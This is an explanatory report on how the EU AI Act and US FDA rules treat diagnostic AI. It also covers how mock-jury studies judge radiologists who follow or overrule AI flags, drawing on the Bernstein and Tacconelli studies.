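Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage of patients and eligibility for public healthcare. Ordinary diagnostic software is high-risk under a different annex, so a patient with a flagged X-ray will usually have no claim under Article 86.

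The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the amendments final approval in June. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, start on 2 August 2028. For the uses in Annex III they start on 2 December 2027, and the right in Article 86 depends on the same classification. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act is too demanding of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU mostly gained time.

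In the US, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, however well its results are explained. The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, keeps this exclusion.

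For AI that counts as a device, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that companies describe the model, its training data, its performance in different groups of patients and its limitations. The agency also lets companies get approval in advance for specified changes to a model. They must say how they will test each change, but they don't have to submit a new application every time. This makes it more important for hospitals to know which version they are running.

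None of these rules sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful. The AI Act requires suitable levels of accuracy and robustness for the system, but has no measure for the accuracy of the system's explanations. A company could sell a heatmap that barely changes when the network's weights are scrambled without failing any specific test, though it might break general rules against misleading claims. FDA researchers have worked on ways to measure faithfulness, as the study by Lago and colleagues shows, but meeting such measures is not a condition of sale.

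### When a doctor overrules the software

The AI Act wants doctors to be free to override an AI. Jurors may hold it against them. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes a study of mock malpractice trials by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists who had each missed something on a scan, one a brain bleed and the other lung cancer. The study randomly varied what participants learned about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed, from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025):

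| What the participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think of AI as "magic", and that they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

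Hindsight probably adds to the problem. In the hospital with 140 flags for a collapsed lung, 95 are false. Nobody sues a doctor for correctly ignoring a false flag, so a jury sees only a case in which the flag was right. Telling jurors that two thirds of such flags are false would at least show them what the doctor faced. Without that protection, a doctor may order a CT scan for every flag. Bernstein is concerned about such defensive medicine, which costs money and worries patients.

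The reading procedure also affected the verdicts. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, the radiologist had rejected the AI's correct flag of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. The second procedure added both an independent first opinion and an extra reading, so the experiment doesn't show which of them affected the verdicts.

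Both lay people and doctors can judge a physician's decision as more reasonable when it follows an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and asked people to rate the reasonableness of the physician's decision from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American lay people gave an average of 5.45 to a physician who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. German physicians, whose colleagues advise the courts in such cases, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, whether the physician accepted the advice made no meaningful difference to the ratings. The study concerned treatment, so it is only indirect evidence about reading scans.

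None of these experiments, as described, tested the effect of an explanation, so their implications for a doctor who distrusts one are partly guesswork. If a doctor rejects a correct flag because its heatmap looks wrong, a jury may still be harsher than if there had been no AI. The heatmap could make matters worse, since the patient's lawyer could show the jury a picture with the missed bleed highlighted. If the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant instead, it might support the doctor. The results give some reason to record an independent reading before opening the AI's output. A written note on why the explanation seemed wrong might also help, though nobody has tested that.

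US malpractice law currently leaves responsibility for negligence generally with the physician, and software companies have limited exposure, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when the product harms a patient. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. The association also wants companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A doctor accused of wrongly overruling a product's flag could then show the jury its error rates.
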